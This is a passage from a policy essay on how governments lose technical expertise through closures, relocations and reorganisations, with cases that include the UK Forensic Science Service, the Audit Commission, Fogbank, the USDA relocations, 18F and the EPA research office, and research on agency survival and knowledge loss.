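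Closing the FSS was only partly to blame for these problems. A dishonest analyst could also have worked in a public laboratory, police budgets were falling, and the growing number of phones and computers to examine would have strained any system. But the closure removed the supplier that the government could have told to take over a failed company's cases. It also left the forensic science regulator, who set quality standards, without legal power to enforce them. In 2021 Parliament passed an Act granting that power, and the regulator's code took effect in October 2023, more than eleven years after the FSS closed.

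Later inquiries have been increasingly pessimistic. In 2019 a House of Lords committee found serious weaknesses in funding, leadership and research. In June 2025 the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, set up by a parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice, published a report subtitled *Pulling Out of the Graveyard Spiral*. The commission was concerned that defendants could not find independent experts and that police forces were increasingly testing their own evidence, which the Commons committee had also complained about in 2011.

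### The Audit Commission's auditors change employer

The Audit Commission appointed the auditors of English councils and other local bodies, set their fees and inspected councils' performance. Its staff carried out about 70 percent of the audits, and private firms did the rest. In August 2010 Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for local government, announced that he would abolish it, which he expected to save £50 million a year. The government later put the saving at £1.2 billion over ten years.

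Part of the saving came from stopping inspections that many councils disliked. That part came from the state doing less, so it is weak evidence on whether private auditors are more efficient. But in 2012 about 700 of the Commission's auditors moved to private firms, mainly Grant Thornton, KPMG and Ernst & Young, and audit fees fell by up to 40 percent. The Commission closed at the end of March 2015.

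For several years under the new system, audits cost less, experienced people still did them, and nearly all councils met the deadline. Then the share of accounts that auditors finished on time collapsed. The figures before 2022–23 come from the National Audit Office, and the last one comes from *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026).

| Financial year | Accounts audited on time |
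|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 87% |
| 2018–19 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 1% |

The deadline changed several times, ranging from July to November, so the years are not strictly comparable, but these changes do not explain the fall from 87 percent to 1 percent.

### Why the audits stopped arriving

In evidence to Parliament, Research for Action, a group that investigates council finances, blames the abolition for the crisis. The group is partly right, but 87 percent of audits were still delivered on time three years after the Commission closed, so the crisis must have had other causes as well.

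After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, regulators in every sector wanted more evidence before they accepted an audit as adequate. Council auditors had to spend far longer checking the value of roads, buildings and pension funds. Councils had also cut their own finance teams, so auditors often received poor accounts, and some councils had made complicated commercial investments. The pandemic then disrupted the work of both councils and auditors.

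The transfer gave the firms experienced auditors whom the state had trained, but it made no one responsible for training their successors. The firms had won contracts at low prices and found it hard to justify hiring for work that paid less than auditing companies. They trained too few people to replace the Commission's former staff, who gradually retired or moved to other work. This gradual loss probably explains much of the delay before problems appeared.

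Sir Tony Redmond, a former council treasurer and local government ombudsman, reviewed local audit for the government in September 2020. He found that fees were too low and that no organisation was in charge of the whole system. One body appointed auditors, another wrote the audit code, and others registered the firms and inspected their work. Redmond recommended a single new organisation to take on these duties. Ministers did not want to create another public body, so they gave the job of coordination to the audit regulator.

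The backlog grew until the government set legal cut-off dates for publishing old accounts. Auditors who hadn't finished by then had to issue a disclaimer, a statement that they could not give an opinion. The accounts were published, but many had not been properly audited. The next year's auditor then had no reliable opening figures and tended to issue a disclaimer too.

The problem spread to the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of councils and central government. The head of the National Audit Office refused to give an opinion on them for a third year, according to Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026). More councils sent in data than before, but only 5 percent had submitted audited accounts for 2024–25 on time. Hansard's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025)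 records Miatta Fahnbulleh, a local government minister, telling MPs in October 2025 that "the local audit system is broken" and citing its fragmentation and its shortage of capacity and skills.

The cheap contracts substantially reduced councils' fees. Nobody seems to have compared that saving with the later cost of clearing the backlog, rebuilding the system and missing problems in councils' finances, so the government's £1.2 billion figure remains a forecast of gross savings.

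### Building a new audit office

In December 2024 a new government proposed a Local Audit Office, similar to the body Redmond had recommended four years earlier. Parliament created it in the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026. It opened around the start of December 2026, more than eleven years after the Commission closed, and will take on its duties in stages until April 2027.

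The office will appoint councils' auditors, set their standards and check the quality of their work, according to Eichler (2026) in *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair*. Ministers can also ask it to examine councils whose accounts are repeatedly late or inadequate, and it will publish a summary of its findings. It takes over appointments from Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), the company that has run the contracts since 2015. Eichler reported that PSAA's chair, Bill Butler, was to chair the new office, and that MPs endorsed him in June. His appointment keeps some institutional memory, but it also puts someone who helped run the failed system in charge of repairing it.

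The new office can't quickly supply the missing auditors. *Survey reveals audit still struggling* (Lepper, 2026) reports that Butler gave MPs a stark warning in June about the state of local audit, even though the backlog had been cleared. The UK government's *Local Audit Transition Plan* sets out plans for some public audit teams alongside the private firms. That would partly restore the arrangement of 2010, when the state employed its own auditors and could compare their costs with the firms'.

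To keep the office from judging its own work, *Providers of audit services* (2026), a new part of the audit legislation, requires it to have independent people inspect any audits it decides to carry out and to send the inspectors' reports to the minister.

Rebuilding will take years. On 30 November the ministry began consulting on publication deadlines for councils' 2028–29 and 2029–30 accounts, according to MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026). The consultation closes on 8 February 2027. Until the office can recruit or train enough auditors, it will depend on the same few firms.

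## 1976 to 2026: Studies of agency survival, staff loss and forgetting

For *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations inside the US cabinet departments of 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. His count is a better guide to how often agencies end than famous closures are, because people mostly write about the closures that caused trouble.

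But Kaufman compared agencies at only two points in time, so his method missed short-lived ones that opened and closed in between, such as an office that lasted from 1933 to 1943. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) raised this objection. Lewis used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies founded since 1946, and followed each one to the end of 1997. By then 251 had ended, or 59 percent. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, gives the same figure, but Lewis's paper prints 62 percent.

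These counts measure what happened to organisations, but not to their expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the National Biological Service both count as dead, yet OTA's staff scattered, while most of the Biological Service's people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

### Is a renamed agency dead?

Researchers disagree about what counts as the end of an agency. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies of survival and concluded that the definitions differed too much to pool the results. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied British public bodies at arm's length from ministers, counted a change of name as an ending. Lewis counted it only if the agency's location and functions also changed. James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, disregarded name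 changes and counted a British executive agency as ended when its formal management structure ended.

| Study | Bodies | What counts as an end | Share that ended | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 in US cabinet departments, 1923–1973 | A break in the organisation's boundaries | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies founded 1946–1997 | Closure, or a new name, location and function together | 59% | 1.2% |
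| Greasley and Hanretty | UK arm's-length bodies over 23 years | Closure, merger, reorganisation or a new name | 58% | 2.5% |
| James and colleagues | 153 UK executive agencies, 1989–2012 | The end of the agency's management structure | 71% | 3.1% |

The American AI testing centre, now on its third name, would count as terminated twice under Greasley and Hanretty's rule. It would not count as terminated under Lewis's, because it has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

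Definitions explain only part of the gap between the two countries. James and colleagues ignored renamings and still found the highest rate of all. Another likely reason is that British ministers can easily close an executive agency. The contrast also appears in whole departments. According to the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010), Britain created 25 departments between 1980 and 2009 and had already lost 13 of them, while the United States created two and kept both.

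Kuipers and colleagues recommend that researchers stop describing agencies as living or dying, and instead record each new name, new parent body, merger or split separately. Researchers interested in expertise could then check how each kind of change affected staff.

### Which agencies are most at risk

Lewis estimated each agency's hazard, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. In his model, an agency's circumstances multiply a baseline hazard h₀ that varies with its age t:

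h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a circumstance, such as creation by statute, and each b is its estimated effect. For creation by statute, b is −0.73. Since exp(−0.73) is about 0.48, agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those the executive set up.

Politics mattered about as much. The hazard of closure rose by about 67 percent when a different party held the presidency than at the agency's founding. It roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House, presumably because the agency's defenders then controlled neither and could not block a closure.

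The figure for statutes is directly relevant to proposals to codify a technical office, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An agency with a statute usually had many supporters in Congress to begin with, and their support, rather than the statute, may protect it. Of the six studies in the Kuipers review that tested whether a legal basis helps agencies survive, three found that it does and three found no effect. Lewis also left out research institutions, purely advisory bodies and any office too small to be listed in the government manual, which excludes most offices like those that test AI models.

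Age is another risk factor. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that American agencies were most likely to end about five years after they began. They attribute this to the few years Congress needs to learn how well a new agency performs.

They also found that closures were less common when the deficit was high, the opposite of what most people would expect. Closing an agency costs money immediately, as it did with the Bureau of Mines, and saves money later.

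James and colleagues found that British agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be abolished than those that missed them. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with a lot of press coverage, and the replacements performed no better. Official targets are a crude measure, since an agency can meet all of them while doing mediocre technical work, but a testing office still probably can't rely on the quality of its tests to keep it open. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat safer, but a testing body usually gets its other income by charging the companies it tests, as the Building Research Establishment did.

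### The price of reorganising

The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, counted 93 reorganisations of departments and other public bodies between May 2005 and June 2009. It surveyed the 51 most significant and put their gross cost at £780 million, or about £15 million each. The bodies reported £550 million of this, and consultants estimated the rest by using the costs of similar reorganisations to fill gaps in the replies.

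Staff costs, mostly redundancy payments and pay rises for people who had joined better-paid colleagues, made up 41 percent of the total. Branding and communications, which even the simplest renaming requires, made up only 4 percent.

The auditors acknowledged that reorganising could destroy expertise and institutional memory, but found these losses hard to quantify and left them out. The £15 million therefore excludes the loss that matters most to a technical body. It is also a poor guide for small teams, because the 42 reorganisations missing from the survey mainly affected fewer than 20 staff or budgets under £5 million.

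The National Audit Office also could not weigh the costs against the benefits, because none of the departments that answered had set measures for the improvements they expected. One finance director told the auditors that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were."

After the 2010 election, the new UK government proposed abolishing 262 public bodies. Departments expected to save £2.6 billion by March 2015, after transition costs of at least £830 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government bodies* (2012). But 65 percent of the bodies on the list had spent nothing in 2009–10, so the number of abolitions was a poor measure of how much work the state was giving up.

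The Institute for Government, a British think tank, has tried to price the disruption as well. It assumes that 20 percent of staff lose 20 percent of their productivity for ten months, as Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, reports. That works out at one-thirtieth of a year's pay bill:

0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12 ≈ 0.033

The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the loss at £34 million for the business and energy department that Theresa May created in 2016, on top of direct costs of about £15 million. Aligning pay can cost far more than either. When the Department for Work and Pensions opened in 2001, bringing its two groups of staff onto similar salaries cost £140 million.

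There is some evidence of disruption. The Institute for Government reports that staff engagement scores fell in the new business department in a year when they rose across the civil service. But the 20 percent figures are assumptions, and the formula treats all staff as back to normal after ten months. For a team of 30 specialists, the estimated loss is one person's work for one year. The team could easily lose more than that if the only person who understands its test software resigns.

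### Bodies that never stop reorganising

A single reorganisation may do little lasting harm if people then have time to settle. *More reforms, less innovation?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2017) examined the effects of repeated reorganisation on 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. It compared survey answers about each body's culture with a database of every structural change since 1980. The database covered mergers, gains and losses of tasks, changes of legal form and moves to a different minister, but not changes of name alone. Bodies with many reforms in quick succession were less inclined to innovate, even though governments often restructure agencies to make them more innovative.

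The paper explains this with threat-rigidity, a theory from organisational psychology. Managers who feel threatened take more decisions themselves, and their staff stick to established routines because they could lose their jobs over a mistake during a reshuffle. The effect of one reform should fade, but it cannot if another follows too soon.

*Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020) also links repeated reform to staff seeing more risk in speaking up about controversial issues, and to organisations paying more attention to political signals. For a body that has to report unwelcome test results, these changes may be worse than a loss of creativity.

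The Flemish studies can't fully establish cause. Ministers may restructure bodies that are already rigid, and the surveys recorded people's opinions of their workplaces, not the workplaces' output. The mechanism doesn't depend on size, though, and a small team has fewer managers to protect it from the next change.

### When experienced officials leave

Two large studies of American federal personnel records reach different conclusions about whether elections drive out career staff. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used records from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially from agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso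 and Guo Xu matched records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no such cycle in departures across the civil service as a whole.

Both can be right, because senior officials are a small group who work closely with new political appointees, while most civil servants rarely meet one. A technical office with a few dozen staff has only a handful of senior people, so departures too few to noticeably change a national average could still remove most of its leadership. Newer counts of such losses come from American office relocations since 2019.

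Spenkuch and colleagues also found that, among those who stayed, procurement officers serving under a president of the other party had contract overruns about 8 percent larger than average. They compared the same officers under different presidents, so differences in skill can't explain the result. They suggest that lower morale is the cause.

None of these studies measures what a public service loses when its staff are replaced. The best evidence on that comes from Brazil, where mayors control most primary schools and can appoint many headmasters and some teachers. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the ruling party barely lost with towns where it barely won. The result of such a close election is nearly a matter of chance, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike. Comparing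 all towns that changed parties with all those that didn't would be misleading, since voters may throw out a mayor because the schools are already getting worse.

A year after a change of party, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers. Test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a drop roughly a third the size of the gain from successful measures such as smaller classes. In the same towns, neither staff turnover nor scores changed at schools the mayor did not control, so crime, a weak local economy or anything else that would have affected every school is unlikely to explain the results.

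The share of the budget going to education briefly rose, so money was not the cause either. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but Akhtari and colleagues calculated that these differences could not account for the whole fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration. A reanalysis, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services: A Replication* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor differences.

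The size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen at a laboratory or testing office, which hires differently and has no exam scores to compare. The damage to working relationships is more likely to occur there too, because even a fully qualified replacement has to learn who knows what, and several replacements who arrive together have few colleagues to ask.

### How quickly know-how fades

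Economists have measured forgetting mainly in factories, where they can count the hours of labour that go into each ship or aircraft. Hours usually fall as a factory gains experience. To allow for forgetting, researchers treat experience as a stock that grows with production and shrinks with time:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here K is the stock of experience, q is the month's output and λ is the share of earlier experience that remains after a month. If λ is 1, the factory loses no experience.

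In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They estimated a monthly λ of about 0.75, which implies that a yard that stopped work for a year would have kept only 3 percent of its experience.

This is a very fast rate of loss, and probably an overestimate. Peter Thompson returned to the archives for better data and, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), estimated a loss of only a few percent a month. At 5 percent a month, a yard would still have a little over half its experience after a year. Thompson had shown earlier that some of the yards' apparent learning came from new equipment, which suggests that other changes in a shipyard can easily be mistaken for gains or losses of knowledge.

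C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines Lockheed's TriStar, an airliner whose production slumped in the 1970s and later recovered. It finds that about 61 percent of experience survived each year, which is closer to Thompson's figure. Experience with one version of the aircraft was also only partly useful for building another version.

None of these rates applies directly to an AI testing team, because a shipyard builds the same vessel repeatedly, whereas a testing team gets a different model each time and changes its tests to suit. Benkard's finding about aircraft versions is probably the most relevant, since experience of testing last year's models should help only partly with this year's. If so, when a testing team stops for a year, its members forget some of what they learned, and what they remember becomes less useful.

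### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The United States produced it in quantity until the 1980s, but had to relearn how to make it after starting to refurbish those warheads around 2000. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, had assumed that it could restart production because the material had been made before.

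The Government Accountability Office reported in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it delayed the programme by at least a year and cost about $69 million. A later account from Los Alamos National Laboratory adds that the original workers had not known about one of the conditions their success depended on, so even a complete set of their instructions would have left it out.

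NNSA lost this knowledge because production stopped and nobody had a reason to practise, even though the agency had neither closed nor changed its name. A new mandate could cause the same loss at a testing office.

Fogbank is an extreme case, however, because the work was secret and no university or company could have preserved the knowledge. Much of AI evaluation is published, and companies and non-profits do similar work. A government that lost its own testers could hire some from these organisations, but it would still lose its classified methods and unpublished results.

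### Where a government keeps its memory

Christopher Pollitt, a British scholar of public administration, thought modern governments had become unusually forgetful. In *Institutional Amnesia* (2000), he blamed constant restructuring, staff who change jobs every few years, computer systems that can't read files from older ones, and a management culture that values change over experience. Alastair Stark's *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019) drew on research into how Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand used the lessons of disaster inquiries. Stark also puts much of the blame on turnover and reorganisation, because a department may accept an inquiry's lessons and then lose the people who understood why they mattered.

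In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (2018), Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube, Heather Lovell and Rodney Scott describe institutional memory as something people maintain by telling one another what happened and why. They object to treating it as a store that an organisation fills and then loses. The people who share these accounts may work in several departments or outside government, so a policy's history can outlast the office that ran it.

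If Pollitt is right, then before a government closes an office, it should protect the files and persuade experienced staff to stay. If Corbett and colleagues are right, it should also keep former staff in touch with their successors and with one another.

The revival of the Administrative Conference through its scattered former members supports the second view. But Fogbank shows that knowledge can be lost when a network is small and its members retire. The Building Research Establishment's 2001 cladding test fits neither view well, because it was forgotten even though the report and the people who knew about it were still there. Institutional memory also depends on someone asking the right question, or feeling free to raise the matter unasked.

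### Losing scientists

Research on scientists comes closest to the situation of a small technical team. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the effects of losing people with those of losing equipment. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German and Austrian universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of the buildings. The damage varied greatly between departments for reasons unrelated to how good their research was.

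Waldinger found that when a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. The loss of leading scientists was especially harmful, partly because they had attracted other good scientists.

This finding should apply to a technical agency better than the shipyard figures do, because the departments, like an agency, depended on a few specialists who were hard to replace. The exact numbers are unlikely to apply, since these departments lost their colleagues to persecution and then worked through a dictatorship and a war.

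Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. An agency that loses its best-known expert may therefore also reduce the output of outside researchers who worked with that person.

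*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, reports a more hopeful result. After a star scientist died, researchers who had never worked with the star published more in the field, often bringing in ideas from elsewhere. Departures can make room for newcomers, which is the best argument against trying to keep every expert forever. But those newcomers already had laboratories and could read the same journals as everyone else. Outsiders replacing a government testing team would also need the team's access to unreleased models.

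## 2019 to 2026: Technical offices moved, closed and cut in the United States

In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture told most of the staff at two research agencies that their jobs were moving from Washington to Kansas City, about 1,000 miles west. They had until the end of September to decide whether to go. More than half of the staff at each agency left instead.

The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study farm markets, food prices and the rural economy. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) distributes research money, mainly to universities. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) covers both agencies for two years after the move and has better figures than exist for any other American relocation. By July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent full-time staff, half as many as in 2016.

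The losses did the most damage where a few people ran a whole process. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff in one year. By the end of March 2020, it had made payments on none of that year's 454 formula grants to universities, compared with 99 percent at the same point a year earlier. NIFA borrowed five budget staff from another agency and hired replacements, and nearly all the money was being paid out by the end of May. Competitive grants also took longer, with the median time rising from 205 days to 235.

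ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020, but its short forecasts for commodity markets came out as usual because managers put them first, as a statute requires them. People who read only the forecasts might not have noticed that half the staff had left.

### Full offices with new staff

Both agencies had nearly recovered their numbers by September 2021. GAO also counted how long people had worked there.

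| Permanent full-time staff at the end of the fiscal year | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERS, total | 273 | 193 | 246 |
| ERS, more than two years' service | 229 | 88 | 83 |
| NIFA, total | 288 | 183 | 246 |
| NIFA, more than two years' service | 236 | 56 | 51 |

Between 2020 and 2021, total staff numbers rose while the number of experienced staff kept falling. In 2021 NIFA had 15 percent fewer staff than before the move, but 78 percent fewer with more than two years' service. By June 2022 it had more staff than in 2018, so the damage was no longer visible in its total headcount.

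Length of service is a rough measure of expertise, since a new recruit may have spent 20 years studying the same subject at a university. Output also recovered. ERS issued about as many research reports in 2021 as before the move, and NIFA processed its next round of competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. ERS's employee engagement score fell from 67 to 37 in 2019 but reached 79 in 2021.

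But GAO counted reports and days, which are poor measures of whether the research was good or the grants went to the right projects. An ERS research report can take two years, so employees who had since left probably started some of the reports published in 2021. More than a year after the move, some farmers had less confidence in the agencies' work, according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*.

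Tom Vilsack, the next agriculture secretary, told senators in May 2022 that the two agencies had needed to hire about 450 people to rebuild their staff to 650, Federal News Network reported. Rebuilding also required some departures from the original plan. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, and its managers thought this had brought in more candidates. Almost a third of ERS's staff were still in Washington.

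### The case for Kansas City

The department said it was moving because it had trouble recruiting in Washington, where housing was expensive and commutes were long. It also wanted staff closer to farmers and universities, and it expected to save more than $300 million over 15 years.

The savings figure is weak. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that the department had left out the cost of losing and replacing staff. The department had in effect assumed that nobody would quit, although internal briefings had predicted that 65 to 75 percent of ERS's staff would leave if it moved out of the region. The department replied that it did not have to do a full cost-benefit analysis, and disputed the standards GAO had applied.

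The argument that moving the Economic Research Service (ERS) would help it recruit is stronger. ERS had already shrunk from 317 people in 2015 to 273 in 2018, though a government-wide hiring freeze in 2017 may explain part of the decline. But the Department of Agriculture ruled out some cities that ranked highly for recruitment because they lacked a large enough building or cost too much to live in.

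Many employees thought the move was really meant to get rid of them. KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021) reports that the administration ordered the move after Congress refused its proposed deep cuts to the department's research agencies. Mick Mulvaney, then the president's acting chief of staff, joked that the move was "a wonderful way to streamline government." If the aim was to shrink the agencies, it worked for about two years, until the next secretary refilled the jobs.

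### The Bureau of Land Management goes west and comes back

The Bureau of Land Management manages about 245 million acres of public land, mostly in the West. In 2019 it announced that its headquarters would move from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and that other headquarters jobs would go to offices across the western states. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021) reports that 176 people were required to relocate, of whom 41 accepted and 135 left their jobs.

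Vacancies at headquarters rose from 121 to 326 within eight months. The bureau covered the gaps by borrowing people from its state offices, which left those offices short-staffed. Most of the 13 managers GAO interviewed described delays in issuing or clarifying policy, and one office was making decisions from outdated guidance. Hiring restrictions made these problems worse, so the move was not the only cause.

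Basing the managers of western land in the West is a reasonable idea, and the bureau might have made better decisions there. Nobody can tell whether it did, because the bureau never followed the recommendation in GAO (2020) to set measures of whether the move was working. In September 2021 a new interior secretary announced that the headquarters would return to Washington.

The Agriculture Department is now trying relocation again on a much larger scale. Its July 2025 plan would send thousands of jobs from the Washington area to five hubs, including Kansas City and Raleigh, North Carolina. Union officials had suggested Raleigh in 2019 because some staff could have kept their homes near Washington and commuted weekly. GAO reported in *Department of Agriculture*, published in November 2026, that the department did not answer requests for any analysis behind the plan. Heckman (2026) reports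 in *Planning behind USDA employee relocations ‘unknown,’ after agency chief rebuffs watchdog’s review* that the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, dismissed the review as "veiled partisan shenanigans".

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had not studied likely departures before ordering staff to relocate, although its internal data showed that it was preparing for heavy turnover, according to *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). The department later said that most of the staff asked to relocate would do so. In *USDA employees dispute 'inflated' claim that most staff asked to relocate will* (Heckman, 2026), employees said they had nothing to lose by saying yes, even if they did not intend to move. The plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit are trying to stop the plan.

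Many of the experts have already left. The department shrank from about 91,000 employees to 73,000 between December 2024 and March 2026, before most of the new moves could have had much effect. NIFA lost 41 percent of its staff, the largest share of any agency in the department, only a few years after it finished refilling its offices.

### 18F's guides and code

18F was a team of designers, engineers and procurement specialists in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles the government's buildings and purchasing. It started in 2014 and was named after GSA's address at 18th and F Streets. Other agencies paid 18F to build software or to help them buy software without being overcharged.

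GSA closed 18F overnight on 1 March 2025 and dismissed about 90 people. Because GSA cut the whole unit, good ratings or long service could not save anyone's job. In a public letter, the former staff wrote that they had immediately lost access to their computers and could not hand over their work. They had been helping the weather service with its website and the State Department with passport applications.

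18F left its methods better documented than most closed offices have. It wrote most of its code in public and published guides on how to interview users, write plainly and make websites accessible. One guide, on buying custom software at lower risk, recommends that an agency hire a small team for a short period, look at working software every couple of weeks, and keep ownership of the code so that it can change contractors. When 18F's website went offline, volunteers could put copies of the guides back up because anyone may reuse them.

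18F used to send agencies an engineer who could judge whether working software was any good. A contracting officer can't get that judgment from a guide that recommends inspecting the software. Unusually, an agency could bring in 18F through an agreement between two government bodies, without running a full competition for a contractor. Former staff can offer the same advice from a private company, but the agency then has to buy it through the procurement process that the guide was meant to improve.

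Several products that 18F helped start, including the sign-in service Login.gov, had become separate programmes before 2025 and kept running. Like the parts of the Bureau of Mines that survived, they had a steady set of users.

GSA told the staff that 18F was not critical. Older evidence supports a complaint about cost. In 2016 GSA's inspector general found that 18F had lost more than $31 million since it opened and that its staff spent over half their time on work they could not bill. But those were start-up years, and GSA does not seem to have published a similar account when it closed the unit. 18F also overlapped with the US Digital Service, another team of technologists, which the White House set up the year 18F opened.

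### The US Digital Service becomes DOGE

President Obama created the US Digital Service in August 2014, after engineers from outside government helped rescue the failing health insurance website HealthCare.gov. On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed it the United States DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS. DOGE stands for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk.

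Keeping the old office was useful to the new administration because it already had money, staff and working relationships across the government. The order moved it out of the White House budget office and required agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. Before the order, the Digital Service had usually needed an agency's invitation.

Its staff had joined to repair public services and now worked for an organisation that was cancelling contracts and cutting jobs. The administration dismissed about 40 of them in mid-February. On 25 February another 21, about a third of those who remained, resigned together, writing, "We will not use our skills as technologists to compromise core government systems."

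The office therefore gained authority while losing the people who knew the systems best. Its new recruits included capable programmers, but few had worked on government systems, which are full of old code and exceptions that exist because of laws few people remember.

The administration's best argument is that a president may decide what his own staff work on. The Digital Service had no statute, and Congress had let Nixon dissolve his science office in 1973 for much the same reason. That argument justifies the new mission, but it doesn't show that the old work was worthless. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

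### The EPA's research office

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a separate Office of Research and Development, with about 1,540 positions in early 2025. Its scientists studied how pollution harms people and ecosystems, and other parts of the agency used the results to write rules. In May 2025 managers encouraged the scientists to apply for roughly 500 research jobs elsewhere in the agency. In July the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, announced the office's closure. A smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which reports to Zeldin's office, took over part of its work.

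The EPA argued that scientists should work beside the people who need their results. It planned to put more than 130 specialists on overdue chemical and pesticide reviews, including reviews of over 500 new chemicals. It also announced savings of $748.8 million across the whole agency, which had shrunk from 16,155 employees to 12,448. The savings from closing the research office can't be determined from that total.

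The research office could be slow. It ran the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses how toxic chemicals are. IRIS published a draft assessment of inhaled formaldehyde in 2010, a National Academies panel criticised it heavily, and the final version came out in 2024. Manufacturers had complained about the programme for years.

However, scientists who work for the office that approves chemicals may be less independent, because their manager has a deadline for approving chemicals. A similar worry led Congress to give the new nuclear regulator its own research staff in 1974. The EPA has moved in the opposite direction, and the risk to independence is greatest when a finding would force the agency to tighten a rule.

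IRIS's old assessments are still in use, but most of the team that wrote them no longer works there. ProPublica reported in October 2025 that only eight of the 55 scientists it had identified from recent assessments still worked in the office, and that a finished assessment of PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals", remained unpublished.

These toxicity values matter because they turn a measurement of pollution into an estimate of harm. In the simplest case, a person's added lifetime risk of cancer is the concentration they breathe, c, multiplied by the chemical's unit risk, u:

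risk = c × u

IRIS's 2016 assessment of ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, gives an added lifetime cancer risk of about 0.005 for each microgram per cubic metre of air breathed from birth. Breathing 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime would therefore add a risk of about 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000.

The EPA used to publish such estimates for the whole country. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, describes how Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, used them to map sterilisation plants. Minovi found that more than 14 million people lived within five miles of a sterilisation plant or other facility that emitted ethylene oxide. The map marked 23 plants that the EPA had linked to raised cancer risk. Campaigners used it to press for tighter limits.

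In April 2026 the EPA released its latest air toxics data a year late and, for the first time in nearly 25 years, without cancer risk estimates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026). The agency's air office produced those estimates, and there is no direct evidence that closing the research office led to their removal. Outsiders can still estimate the risk by combining the raw data with the old toxicity values, but this takes skills that most people living near a plant don't have. For a chemical that IRIS never finished assessing, there may be no toxicity value to use.

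### Counting what CISA has left

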